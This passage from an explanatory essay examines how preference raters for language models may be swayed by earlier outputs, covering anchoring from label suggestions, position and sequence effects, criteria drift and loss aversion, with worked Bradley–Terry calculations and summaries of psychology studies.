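The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Workers were no less willing to use the tags when told they came from an AI. Full agreement was most common when the themes were already highlighted on the form. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from the open model Llama 3.1, a majority of workers applied 65% of the suggested themes.

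Majority voting makes the change look larger than it was for each worker. As a rough calculation, suppose that every worker applies any suggested theme independently with the same probability p. The chance that at least three of five apply it is then

$$P(\text{majority}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The formula gives 41% when p is 45% and 84% when p is 70%, so an increase of 25 percentage points per person would be enough to double the overlap in the majority labels. The real workers reached full agreement more often than the formula predicts, so some themes must have been much more obvious than others. The 25 points are therefore only a rough estimate, but the effect is still large. A preference dataset with one rater per pair would show the individual shift without the amplification from voting.

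The workers' labels also changed how good GPT-4 appeared to be. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's themes against the majority labels with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that were in the reference set with the share of the reference set that the model found. A perfect match scores 1. The same GPT-4 answers scored .47 against labels from unassisted workers and .79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as a text list. The theme "Basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, enough to change a researcher's conclusion about why people said they got vaccinated.

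Some of this movement could be improvement, since a worker with 20 themes to consider may overlook one and a suggestion can remind them of it. Without an expert answer key, we can't tell how many of the accepted suggestions were right. Workers with suggestions felt more confident, took no less time, and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they don't seem to have stopped reading. But the unassisted workers had disagreed with GPT-4 about more than half of its themes, and they probably hadn't just overlooked all of them.

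Other label-suggestion studies found less bias. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reviews several in which experts used suggestions without any measurable bias in their labels. In the paper's own study, 21 social science students with no training beyond written guidelines assigned each German tweet about pandemic measures to one of four categories: unrelated, neutral comment, support or opposition.

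A third of the students got no suggestions. Another third got suggestions from a model that Beck, Lee and colleagues had trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The final third got suggestions from the same model in the first round and from a personal version of it in the second. The personal version kept learning from the student's own earlier labels, so a student who accepted mistakes would train it to repeat them. This setup resembles the loop in a preference project, but with only one person and two rounds.

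Students did not become more trusting over time. Those with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, while those with the retrained model accepted 68% and then 69%. Both groups corrected many of the model's mistakes, such as classing a tweet as a comment on pandemic policy because it contained the word "measures". The researchers saw no general amplification of bias, though students varied considerably in how often they accepted their personal models' suggestions.

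A null result from groups of seven rules out only large effects. In the first round, when both groups with suggestions were still using the same model, their accuracy on check tweets already differed by six percentage points (90% and 84%). The suggestions matched the experts on those check tweets more than 90% of the time, so accepting them was usually right. Students without suggestions reached 71% accuracy over the two rounds.

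Beck, Lee and colleagues describe a decision process that helps reconcile their results with those of Schroeder and colleagues. A person who sees a suggestion first asks whether it is correct, and considers alternatives only if the answer is no. This resembles the adjustment account, in which people stop at the first plausible value. Nearly any reasonable suggestion passes the first check when categories are vague, but a person who sees an obvious mistake looks for a better answer. In one such mistake, the model had taken a tweet about a supermodel in a protective suit for a comment on government policy.

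Of the tasks raters do, editing a draft is the most like the setup in Schroeder and colleagues' study. The model's text answers the prompt in front of the rater, many answers are acceptable, and the rater can leave the text unchanged. In an ordinary comparison, the rater also sees model output, but there are two candidates and neither is recommended. The study's overlap figures therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how far earlier outputs shift preference labels.

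### When the earlier suggestion is gone

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether early suggestions still influence people on later items. Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures in ten tables from company reports. Above each table they read a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and they marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the mistakes.

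Half of the participants saw only right suggestions for the first three tables, and the other half saw only wrong ones. Everyone then saw the same seven tables with the same suggestions, four of which were wrong. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to participants' accuracy on those seven tables, the share of wrong suggestions they accepted, or the share of right suggestions they rejected. The sample was large enough that a sizeable effect would probably have been detected.

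Beck, Eckman and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have arrived with beliefs about AI too firm for three examples to change, or they may have checked every suggestion afresh. Their data give the first some support, since participants who had expressed more favourable attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier let more errors through. Another, simpler reason may be that participants could learn that the AI was unreliable only by spotting its mistakes, and they missed many of them. They caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

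This is compatible with Schroeder and colleagues' results because the two experiments tested different things. Schroeder and colleagues compared people who saw a suggestion for an item with people who did not. In *Bias in the Loop*, everybody saw a suggestion for every item, so the experiment could detect whether trust or distrust carried over from earlier figures, but not how far the visible figure shifted their judgment. A figure of 533 for one company doesn't help with the next company's table, so little besides trust in the source could carry over.

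In numerical studies, anchors can influence estimates even after people stop seeing them. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, anchors still worked after twelve intervening questions. Each of those anchors concerned the same attribute of the same object as the estimate, while the numbers in between concerned other things and had little influence. So a remembered anchor can influence a judgment if it answers the question at hand. A suggestion on the screen nearly always does, but a remembered one usually answered some other question. That difference in relevance would explain both these results and why anchors can seem to work only while visible, without assuming that memory is too weak to matter.

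If this applies to preference raters, reusing prompts would matter. A rater who sees the sky prompt in week one, and again in week four with answers from a newer model, may still remember the pond, which answers the same question. The contractors who reportedly recheck Google's responses for each new version could be in this position if they get the same questions again. If prompts are new every week, as in a project where raters write their own, few remembered answers would be relevant to the current question.

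Earlier turns of a conversation fall in between because the rater can see them, but they answered a different request. How much the requests differ depends on the follow-up. If the user asks for a shorter version of the sky explanation, the previous turn is almost a draft of the reply, and the rater may treat it as one, but if the user changes the subject to thunder, the previous turn offers only a general pattern to follow.

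*Bias in the Loop* also required half of its participants to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and this half marked fewer figures as wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Rewriting a paragraph takes far more effort than typing a number from a table, so a rater who edits has a stronger reason to let a weak paragraph stand. The model's text can therefore survive because editing takes effort, even if no anchoring took place.

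These experiments provide almost no evidence either way about raters who spend months with one model and never see the same prompt twice. The main thing such raters could carry from one prompt to the next is a feel for the model's style, but participants in *Bias in the Loop* saw emissions figures, which have no style to get used to.

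## How position and sequence change ratings

A rater may judge the same response differently because it was on the left of the screen, because of what came just before it, or because the rater's idea of a good answer has changed over the past hour. Developers can mostly fix the first problem by shuffling which side each response appears on. The other two are harder to fix because a model's earlier outputs can still influence the rater even when they appear in random order.

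### Left or right, first or second

Suppose raters have a habit of picking the response on the left. We can add this to the Bradley–Terry model as a bonus b:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B) + b\,s), \qquad s = +1 \text{ if A is on the left, } -1 \text{ if on the right}$$

If response A is one point better than response B, and the advantage of being on the left, b, is 1 (an invented and deliberately large figure), raters choose A 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. If the developer assigns sides at random, raters choose A 69% of the time on average. Over many labels, neither response then gains from its side, and two equally good responses are each chosen 50% of the time.

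But raters would have chosen A 73% of the time without the habit, so each label now carries less information about quality. A developer who ignores the side would need about 60% more labels to be as confident that raters prefer A. Recording the side and estimating b recovers some of that loss. Random placement also doesn't correct individual labels, and a label may still have gone to B only because B was on the left.

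Raters have to hear spoken responses one after the other. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024) collected 20,000 preference pairs, randomising which response played first and requiring raters to listen to both in full. On a screen, raters can read in any order. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how they move between the prompt and the two responses, so researchers needn't assume that everyone reads from left to right.

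It is uncertain how strongly preference raters favor the response on one side, and a small bias would be easy to miss because their choices vary so much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

Random placement works against position bias because the side is unrelated to what a response contains. But a response's resemblance to earlier outputs is in its text, so it stays with the response wherever it is placed. A rater who has come to favour explanations built around ponds will favour them on either side of the screen, and shuffling will leave that preference in the labels at nearly full strength.

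### Openings and endings

The opening of a response could also sway a choice. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested this on reward models, not people. They made two copies of an answer, put "I am a woman." in front of one, and had a reward model compare them. One model, built on Llama 2 and trained on upvotes for legal advice on Reddit, preferred the copy with the added sentence almost 99% of the time. When the other copy began "I am a man.", the "woman" copy still won about 90% of the time. The sentence could also outweigh differences in quality. When the researchers added it only to the worse of two answers, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, from about 79%.

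The reward model learned from people's votes, but those voters never compared two answers that differed only in their openings. They may have liked personal openings, or such openings may have been more common in comments that were better for other reasons. The model may also behave oddly on text unlike its training data. So the experiment is good evidence that a reward model can overreact to an opening, but weak evidence that people do.

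For people, the more relevant research concerns how they form an opinion from several pieces of evidence. In 1992 Hogarth and Einhorn proposed that people start from their current opinion and adjust it for each new piece. In a simplified version, the opinion S lies between 0 and 1, and a piece of evidence has strength e:

$$\text{good evidence: } S \to S + e(1-S), \qquad \text{bad evidence: } S \to S - eS$$

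Suppose a rater starts at 0.5 and reads an explanation of why the sky is blue that opens with a clear comparison and ends with a factual error, each with strength 0.5. The rater's opinion rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the error comes first, the opinion falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The same evidence leaves a better impression when the good part comes last. If both parts are good, their order makes no difference, since each closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1.

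Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, also say the model predicts strong recency effects for mixed evidence and no order effects for consistent evidence. Experiments have largely confirmed these predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency even after training to help participants understand the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants judged whether planes were hostile or commercial and got feedback each time, but order still affected their beliefs.

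If raters update their opinion as they read, the ending of a response may count for more than its opening, though one might guess the opposite from the reward models. But preference raters usually give one verdict at the end and can scroll back first. Raters who skim two long responses may also decide before they reach either ending.

### What carries over from one item to the next

In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, bad evidence lowers a high opinion more than a low one. An error of strength 0.5 takes 0.375 off an opinion of 0.75 but only 0.125 off an opinion of 0.25. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues write in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same disconfirming information has more impact when the anchor is larger. A rater who has come to think highly of a model might therefore react more strongly to its next mistake.

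An earlier impression can push the next judgment away from it, which is called *contrast*, or pull it closer, which is called *assimilation*. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each: a very tall person can make others seem shorter (contrast), and an unethical politician can make other politicians seem less ethical (assimilation). A common explanation is that people assimilate when they attend to what two items share and contrast when they attend to how they differ.

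Suppose a rater has just read ten long answers from the current model and liked them. The next prompt comes with one long answer and one short one, and someone who had not seen the earlier ten would choose each half the time. Under assimilation, the rater values the new long answer more because it resembles the earlier ones. If this adds 0.3 points (again an invented number), the rater chooses the long answer 57% of the time. Under contrast, the rater compares it with ten good answers of the same kind and is less impressed. If this subtracts 0.3 points, the rater chooses it 43% of the time.

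This model usually gives long answers, so the first case is a drift of about seven percentage points toward its existing behaviour, and the second is a shift of the same size away from it. Assimilation favours the familiar style, while contrast can favour a departure from it.

Both effects reverse if the rater disliked the ten long answers. Assimilation would then lower the rating of another long answer, and contrast would make it look better than it is. Contrast can also affect how long an answer seems. After ten 400-word answers, a 100-word answer may look shorter than it otherwise would, which helps it with a rater who is tired of padding and hurts it with one who thinks short answers are lazy.

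### Which direction researchers have found

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for assimilation and contrast in existing datasets. They predicted each label from the worker's previous label while controlling for the right answer, which came from experts or from the average of many workers. A positive coefficient on the previous label suggests assimilation, and a negative one suggests contrast.

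In two true-or-false tasks, the coefficients were negative. Among the more accurate workers, the coefficient was −0.17 for judging whether one sentence followed from another and −0.57 for judging which of two events came first. With the second coefficient, a worker with a 50% chance of answering "true" after a "false" would have about a 36% chance after a "true". This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical answers is due to end. A preference rater who has picked the left response four times in a row might similarly feel that it is time to pick the right. If the developer randomises sides, this adds noise but doesn't favour either model.

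The third task was closer to rating a model's responses. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well machine translations captured the meaning of a reference text. Here the coefficient was positive, but only 0.03 for reliable workers, compared with 0.19 for those who had failed quality checks. For the reliable workers, it fell within a set of 100 translations, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last, perhaps as they settled on a scale.

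Mathur and colleagues also found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when they followed a high-scoring translation than when they followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all the workers had seen the translations in the same order. This also suggests that 0.03 is an underestimate, since the "right answer" in that calculation was an average over workers who had seen the same order and presumably shared some of the same bias.

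In a fourth task, workers rated the emotions in news headlines. The researchers found no reliable effect among workers who broadly agreed with the experts. Those workers rated six other qualities between successive ratings of the same emotion, which may have interrupted any carry-over.

Beck and colleagues' study of hate speech is less informative about direction. In that study, 908 people labelled 3,000 tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Early tweets might have made later ones seem mild by contrast, but learning or fatigue could also explain the drop. The researchers lean toward fatigue or boredom.

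They could not test these explanations because each tweet kept the same position for all 15 people who labelled it. The fixed order also makes the decline less certain. The reported margins of error are about as small as 44,550 independent labels would give, but there were only 60 different tweets at each position. If the tweets at the end of the batches happened to be somewhat milder, that would produce part of the decline. Screen layout made a larger difference in the same data. Kern, Eckman and colleagues reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) that annotators labelled between 26.8% and 33.5% of tweets as hateful, depending on how the questions were arranged.

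An annotator interviewed by Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* described something more like contrast. After several subjective texts in a row, they thought they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, but it suggests how contrast could arise when raters have read many similar outputs and begin to look for something different.

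### Circles of different sizes

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, tested contrast under tighter control. Workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific saw circles one at a time and rated each one's size relative to the whole set, on a scale from 1 to 10. They could not change earlier ratings.

In one experiment, 25 workers saw five small circles followed by five large ones, and another 25 saw the five large circles twice. The first group rated the final five circles 8.99 on average, and the second group rated the same circles 6.78.

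Most of that gap was correct, because workers were asked how each circle compared with the others in their set, and the sets were different. Perfect ratings would have averaged 8 for the first group and 5.5 for the second, a slightly larger gap than the observed one. Better evidence of bias comes from within the second group, which gave the five large circles 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second time, although the right answers had not changed. Workers needed time to learn that every circle in their set was large.

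In another experiment, workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and finally the second smallest. The last circle was larger than the first, but only 10 of 50 workers rated it higher. When the researchers asked afterwards which of the two was larger, 25 workers remembered correctly, but 16 of those had still rated them the wrong way round. Their scale had shifted during the task. Like scale distortion, such a shift should affect scores for single responses more than choices between two.

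Wang and Pananjady also propose a way to correct such scores. They assume that people rank each item against the ones they have already seen. If the item in position t is the r-th smallest so far, its expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\frac{r}{t+1}$$

The first circle therefore gets 1/2 whatever its size, because there is nothing to compare it with. In the example above, the five scores would be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1/3. Ranking by raw score wrongly puts the last circle at the bottom. The correction instead finds the rank that best explains each score and inserts the item at that rank. A score of 1/3 in fifth position equals 2/6, so the last circle must be the second smallest and moves above the first.

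Real workers bring expectations, so the researchers allowed for these by treating each worker as having already seen some number of imaginary items. Adding more imaginary items weakens the method's correction. When they applied the method to their own data, it improved the rankings in both experiments described here, although the one with repeated large circles required five or ten imaginary items. In a third experiment, which used every possible order of five circles, the raw scores were already quite accurate and the method overcorrected. The researchers recommend using it to aid judgment, not to replace the original scores.

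The method also assumes contrast, meaning that ratings move away from the previous score. The translation ratings moved toward it, so applying the method to them would probably increase the error. A developer would have to know which direction their raters' scores move before correcting them, and the evidence so far conflicts. The translation study is the closest to response rating and found assimilation, but the effect was small and depended on the quality of the previous translation, not on whether the two translations shared a style.

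Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order, which turns a shared bias into independent noise that averages out over workers. They add that the scores of individual items stay biased when workers share an order. Averaging still requires several workers per item, and a preference dataset may have only one. If the whole queue comes from one model, every rater forms the same general impression of how that model writes, even if the queue is shuffled.

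### When the standard itself changes

Raters can also change their minds about what counts as a good output. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners develop tests for the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model had to identify well-known people and things in tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and a tool used their grades to choose automatic checks.

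The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and some reinterpreted an existing criterion to fit what the model did. For example, two participants began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

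The second kind of change could produce drift toward existing behaviour, because the rater's standard moves toward what the model already does. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, since participants were adapting them to the outputs they were judging. But one participant twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so raters can also keep applying an old standard after they have stopped believing in it.

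In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), ten experts in nutrition or maths teaching and ten lay users wrote criteria for a prompt, read three model outputs, and then revised or added to their criteria. Before reading the outputs, the five dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or ease of understanding. Afterwards, they added an average of 1.4 criteria about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding. One asked for a bulleted list of foods. The researchers found that new criteria often reflected features already in the outputs.

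Participants also reacted against what they read. When an output recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, she added a rule against them. So reading outputs can lead people to ask for more of what a model does or to forbid some of it. The study had no group that revised its criteria without reading outputs, so some additions may have come from thinking about the task for longer.

Things other than the outputs can also change raters' criteria. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people who had first checked responses for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. A rating guide can therefore shift what raters notice, and developers usually write one for that purpose.

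When a rater's standard changes, it is often impossible to tell from the change alone whether the cause is bias or learning. For example, a rater might at first reject any explanation for a ten-year-old that uses the word "scattering". After thirty outputs that all use it, the rater accepts the word as long as the answer explains it. The rater may have realised that children can cope with one new term, or may have stopped expecting anything better.

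To distinguish these, two randomly chosen groups could read outputs from different models and then judge the same new pairs. If people mainly learn about the task from the outputs, the groups' standards should move closer together. If each group comes to favour the habits of the model whose outputs it read, that looks more like bias. Even then, each group might have learned something true from its model that the other group did not.

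An outside measure of quality would help more. For the sky prompt, a researcher could check whether children who read the answer can explain it back. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019) used speakers' ratings of their own emotions as such a measure for speech. Some crowdworkers heard clips in random order, while others heard each stretch of speech in its original order. The second group's ratings were closer to the speakers' own, so the earlier clips gave them useful information as well as influencing them. That group also agreed less with one another, which is another reason not to judge labels by agreement alone.

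## Loss aversion and attachment to the current version

A new version of a model is often better in some ways and worse in others. Suppose last month's version explained why the sky is blue in four sentences, while this month's takes twelve but also explains why sunsets are red. Someone new to both might like them equally, but a rater used to the short answers could prefer the old version because the lost brevity matters more to them than the added thoroughness. Psychologists call this unequal weighting of losses and gains *loss aversion*. It can bias a label only if the rater treats the old answers as a baseline, so that giving up their brevity counts as a loss.

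### From gambles to bundles of attributes

Kahneman and Tversky introduced loss aversion in 1979 as part of prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles. They proposed that people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a *reference point*, usually what they have now, and not by the total wealth it would leave them with. In 1992 they fitted a formula for the value of gaining or losing x dollars:

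$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent makes each further dollar count slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 is λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. With these numbers, winning $100 adds about 58 units of value and losing $100 subtracts about 129. Someone with this value function would refuse a coin toss to win or lose $100. To risk losing $100, they would want a prize of about $251, assuming they give both sides of the coin equal weight.

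Choosing between two explanations involves no gamble. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) extends loss aversion to such choices, including those where the options differ in several attributes. The reference point is then a level of each attribute, such as a certain brevity and a certain thoroughness. In the simplest version, a person compares an option with the reference point on each attribute, multiplies any shortfall by λ, and adds up the results. Moving the reference point can therefore reverse a preference between two unchanged options.

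### Status quo bias and the endowment effect

If people are loss averse, they should tend to keep what they have. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) tested this with 486 students from economics classes. One question asked how to invest an inheritance. In the neutral version, the money had not been invested, and the student chose among several options. In the other version, much of the money was already in one of those options, and the question stated that the costs of switching were insignificant.

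Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that students chose an option more often when the question presented it as the existing arrangement. Extrapolating from these results, they calculated that two options that would otherwise split the vote evenly would split 59 to 41 in favour of the status quo. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is equivalent to adding about 0.36 points to the status quo option's score. The bias grew with the number of options and shrank when a person clearly preferred one of them. If raters show the same bias, it should matter most when two outputs are close in quality, which happens more often as models improve.

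Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the scenarios in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found strong support for the bias in choices about a budget, an investment portfolio and a job at a college, but no substantial support in the choice of a car's colour. One scenario is weak evidence, but choosing a colour is more like judging the style of an answer than dividing a budget is.

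The *endowment effect* is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Loss aversion would explain it, since sellers count giving the thing up as a loss while buyers count getting it as a gain. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, had 400 online participants both sell and buy a lottery ticket. On average, they asked 4.28 experimental dollars and offered 2.47. An experimental dollar was worth one US cent, so the effect appeared even with a few cents at stake.

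However, the same participants showed no loss aversion when they chose between gambles. Their average λ was 0.91, slightly below the value of 1 at which gains and losses count equally. Avoidance of the gambles had a correlation of only 0.17 with how much more people asked than they offered, which means it explained 2.9% of the variation. Mrkva and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.55 in 2020. Zeif and Yechiam suspect that this earlier figure was too high because both tasks in that study listed amounts in increasing order, which may have led some people to treat each list like a multiple-choice test.

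People can be attached to what they have without weighing losses more heavily in general. Xiao and colleagues list other possible causes. People may want to avoid the cost of switching, may know more about the option they already have, or may expect to regret a change more than a failure to act. Composto, Duncan and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, consider an explanation based on attention and memory. According to query theory, people think of reasons for one option before turning to the other, and the first reasons make the later ones harder to recall. A rater who starts with the merits of the familiar answer will therefore think of more merits for it than for the other answer, even if the rater gives losses no extra weight.

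### How large λ is

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got a much lower average of 1.31 in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (2018), and only six of their 19 estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion.

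Brown and colleagues accepted nearly any published or unpublished estimate as originally calculated, including estimates from stock prices and game shows. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments in which people chose among gambles that could bring either a gain or a loss, and only if the raw data were available. They fitted the same model to every dataset, so their average is more consistent, but it comes from 17 articles. Brown and colleagues' higher average is also sensitive to a few very large estimates. In the working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), the raw estimates had a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69.

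We can learn little from either average about comparing texts. In the working paper, 83% of the studies used money as the reward. Brown and colleagues also left out most research comparing buying and selling prices, because those studies were generally not designed to estimate λ. Those studies involve choices without risk, as preference labeling does. A 2014 meta-analysis by Neumann and Böckenholt may be a closer comparison. It covered 109 estimates from studies of how consumers choose between brands, and put λ at 1.49, or 1.73 after accounting for differences between the studies.

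Gal and Rucker (2018) went further in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, arguing that the evidence doesn't show that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains. Collins (2019) summarises the critique in *The case against loss aversion*, explaining that inertia could account for both status quo bias and the endowment effect. Risky bets provide better evidence, but the effect there also depends on the circumstances, including whether the stakes are large enough to matter. Simonson and Kivetz replied to Gal and Rucker in the same journal that researchers should study these conditions further, but that it was too early to give up on loss aversion.

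Mrkva and colleagues defended loss aversion with new data, finding it in large samples even for losses of a few euros. Zeif and Yechiam reproduced that result and showed how much of it came from the choice of gambles. One task offered a 50% chance of winning $100 against a possible loss of $10, $25, $50 or $100. Since no loss was larger than the gain, even someone answering at random would appear to have a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of about 3.5.

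Loss aversion disappeared for small amounts when Zeif and Yechiam made the possible losses range equally far above and below the gain and showed them in random order. In one study, about half of participants accepted an even bet on winning or losing $6, and the average λ was 0.92. It was 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for losses around $100. The wording also mattered. For the small bets, λ averaged 1.00 when people accepted or rejected a bet and 0.84 when they chose between the bet and getting nothing. The second wording is more like preference labeling, where raters choose the better of two things rather than decide whether to give one up.

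Loss aversion also varies a great deal between people. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) measured it with real stakes in three representative surveys of 3,000 US adults in total. About half were *loss tolerant*, meaning they accepted gambles that would lose money on average. Experts had predicted that 70–90% would be loss averse, as earlier studies, mostly of students, had found. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, so a developer who hires raters by test score might end up with a more loss-averse group than the public.

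### A thorough answer against a brief one

Suppose the new version of the sky answer gains g points of thoroughness and loses l points of brevity, on the scale of the Bradley–Terry scores. If the rater's reference point is the old version, the old answer is worth 0 and the new one is worth g − λl. The chance that the rater picks the new answer is then

$$P(\text{new over old}) = \sigma(g - \lambda l)$$

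With g = l = 1 and λ = 2, this is σ(−1), or 27%. A rater with no reference point weighs the gain and the loss equally and picks the new answer 50% of the time. If the old answer is more typical of the current model, these figures imply a very large drift of 23 percentage points toward existing behaviour.

The estimates of λ disagree enough to change the result completely:

| Where the λ comes from | λ | How often the new answer wins if g = l = 1 |
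|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 formula | 2.25 | 22% |
| Brown and colleagues, mean of 607 estimates | 1.955 | 28% |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, brand choice | 1.49–1.73 | 33–38% |
| Zeif and Yechiam, losses around $100 | 1.54 | 37% |
| Walasek and colleagues, mixed gambles | 1.31 | 42% |
| Zeif and Yechiam, losses averaging $40 | 1.16 | 46% |
| Zeif and Yechiam, losses averaging $6 | 0.92 | 52% |

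The values in the last column are calculated by assuming that a λ estimated from gambles or purchases applies to brevity. A rater might also have a different λ for each attribute and mind a loss of accuracy, for instance, far more than a loss of brevity.

It helps to separate the ordinary difference in quality from the extra weight on the loss:

$$g - \lambda l = (g - l) - (\lambda - 1)\,l$$

The penalty, (λ − 1)l, depends only on what the new version gives up. If an answer improves without getting worse at anything, l is 0 and loss aversion has no effect. With g = 1, such an answer wins 73% of the time whatever λ is. Small trade-offs bring small penalties. If g and l are both 0.2, the new answer still wins 45% of the time at λ = 2. Loss aversion should therefore be most noticeable when a developer changes a model's style substantially, such as from short answers to long ones, and much less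 noticeable when a weekly update changes a few words.

The penalty also depends on which version the rater is used to. If the rater has already switched to the long answers, going back to the short one would gain one point of brevity and lose one of thoroughness. The rater would then choose the short answer 27% of the time. The same rater can thus reject the switch in either direction, which matters when a model changes over many rounds.

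Averages can mislead if raters differ as much as the people surveyed by Chapman and colleagues. Suppose half of the raters have a λ of 2 and the other half a λ of 0.5. The first half would pick the new answer 27% of the time and the second half 62%, or 45% overall. The pool would look nearly neutral, but a developer who bought most of the labels from one half could get quite different data.

### Whether a paid rater has anything to lose

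A paid rater owns neither answer, keeps neither after choosing, and will not have to use the one they pick. People in the status quo experiments learned from the question which option they already had, and people in the endowment experiment learned from the instructions that they had a ticket. A rater choosing between "A" and "B" is not told that they already have either one.

The calculation also requires the rater to compare the new answer with the old one while taking the old one for granted. With both on the screen, a rater might equally well compare each with the other. The long answer is then worth g − λl, the short one is worth l − λg, and the difference between them is

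$$(g - \lambda l) - (l - \lambda g) = (1 + \lambda)(g - l)$$

If g and l are equal, the difference is zero and each answer wins half the time, however loss averse the rater is. If they are unequal, loss aversion makes the rater more decisive but does not bias the rater toward either version. So a loss-averse rater can produce labels with no drift.

A rater could still bring a reference point from earlier work. Some economists define the reference point as what a person expects rather than what they own. In Brown and colleagues' working paper, 18 of the 522 estimates used expectations, while most set the reference point at zero. After a thousand short answers, a rater may expect the next one to be short too, and see a long one as a departure from how answers should be. On this view, loss aversion doesn't require ownership, but the rater still has to care about the departure, and its only effect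 on them is a few more seconds of reading. Zeif and Yechiam's results for small stakes give some reason to expect a λ near 1 in that case, though the stakes they studied were money.

Inertia and loss aversion lead to different predictions about when raters will favour the old version. In an ordinary comparison, neither button counts as doing nothing, so a rater who just wants to avoid effort has no reason to prefer the old version. If inertia causes most status quo bias, as Gal and Rucker suspect, we should see little of that bias in these comparisons. In editing, however, leaving the draft alone is the easy option. The image study by Nabati and colleagues falls between these two cases, since its raters had an explicit baseline but nothing to keep or give up.

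Blind taste tests are perhaps the nearest everyday equivalent to comparing unlabelled answers. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a 1980 advertising campaign in which the Schlitz brewery served its own beer and Budweiser in unmarked containers to 100 people who drank at least two six-packs of Budweiser a week. Between 45% and 55% of these loyal drinkers preferred Schlitz. If years of habit had made Budweiser their reference point for taste, a large majority should have preferred it. The test isn't strong evidence, because the brewery designed it for publicity and many drinkers may have been unable to tell the beers apart, but it suggests that people can be loyal to a brand they don't prefer when the label is hidden.

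Coca-Cola's experience in the 1980s suggests the same thing. In blind tests, consumers, including loyal Coke drinkers, preferred a sweeter new recipe by a large margin. But when the company replaced the original, customers stayed loyal to the old recipe, and by 1988 the revived original was outselling the new one three to one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this to status quo bias. Another possibility is that the new recipe was pleasant for a few sips but too sweet over a whole can. Similarly, a rater who reads one warm, long answer from a chat model may enjoy a style that would annoy someone who gets it forty times a day.

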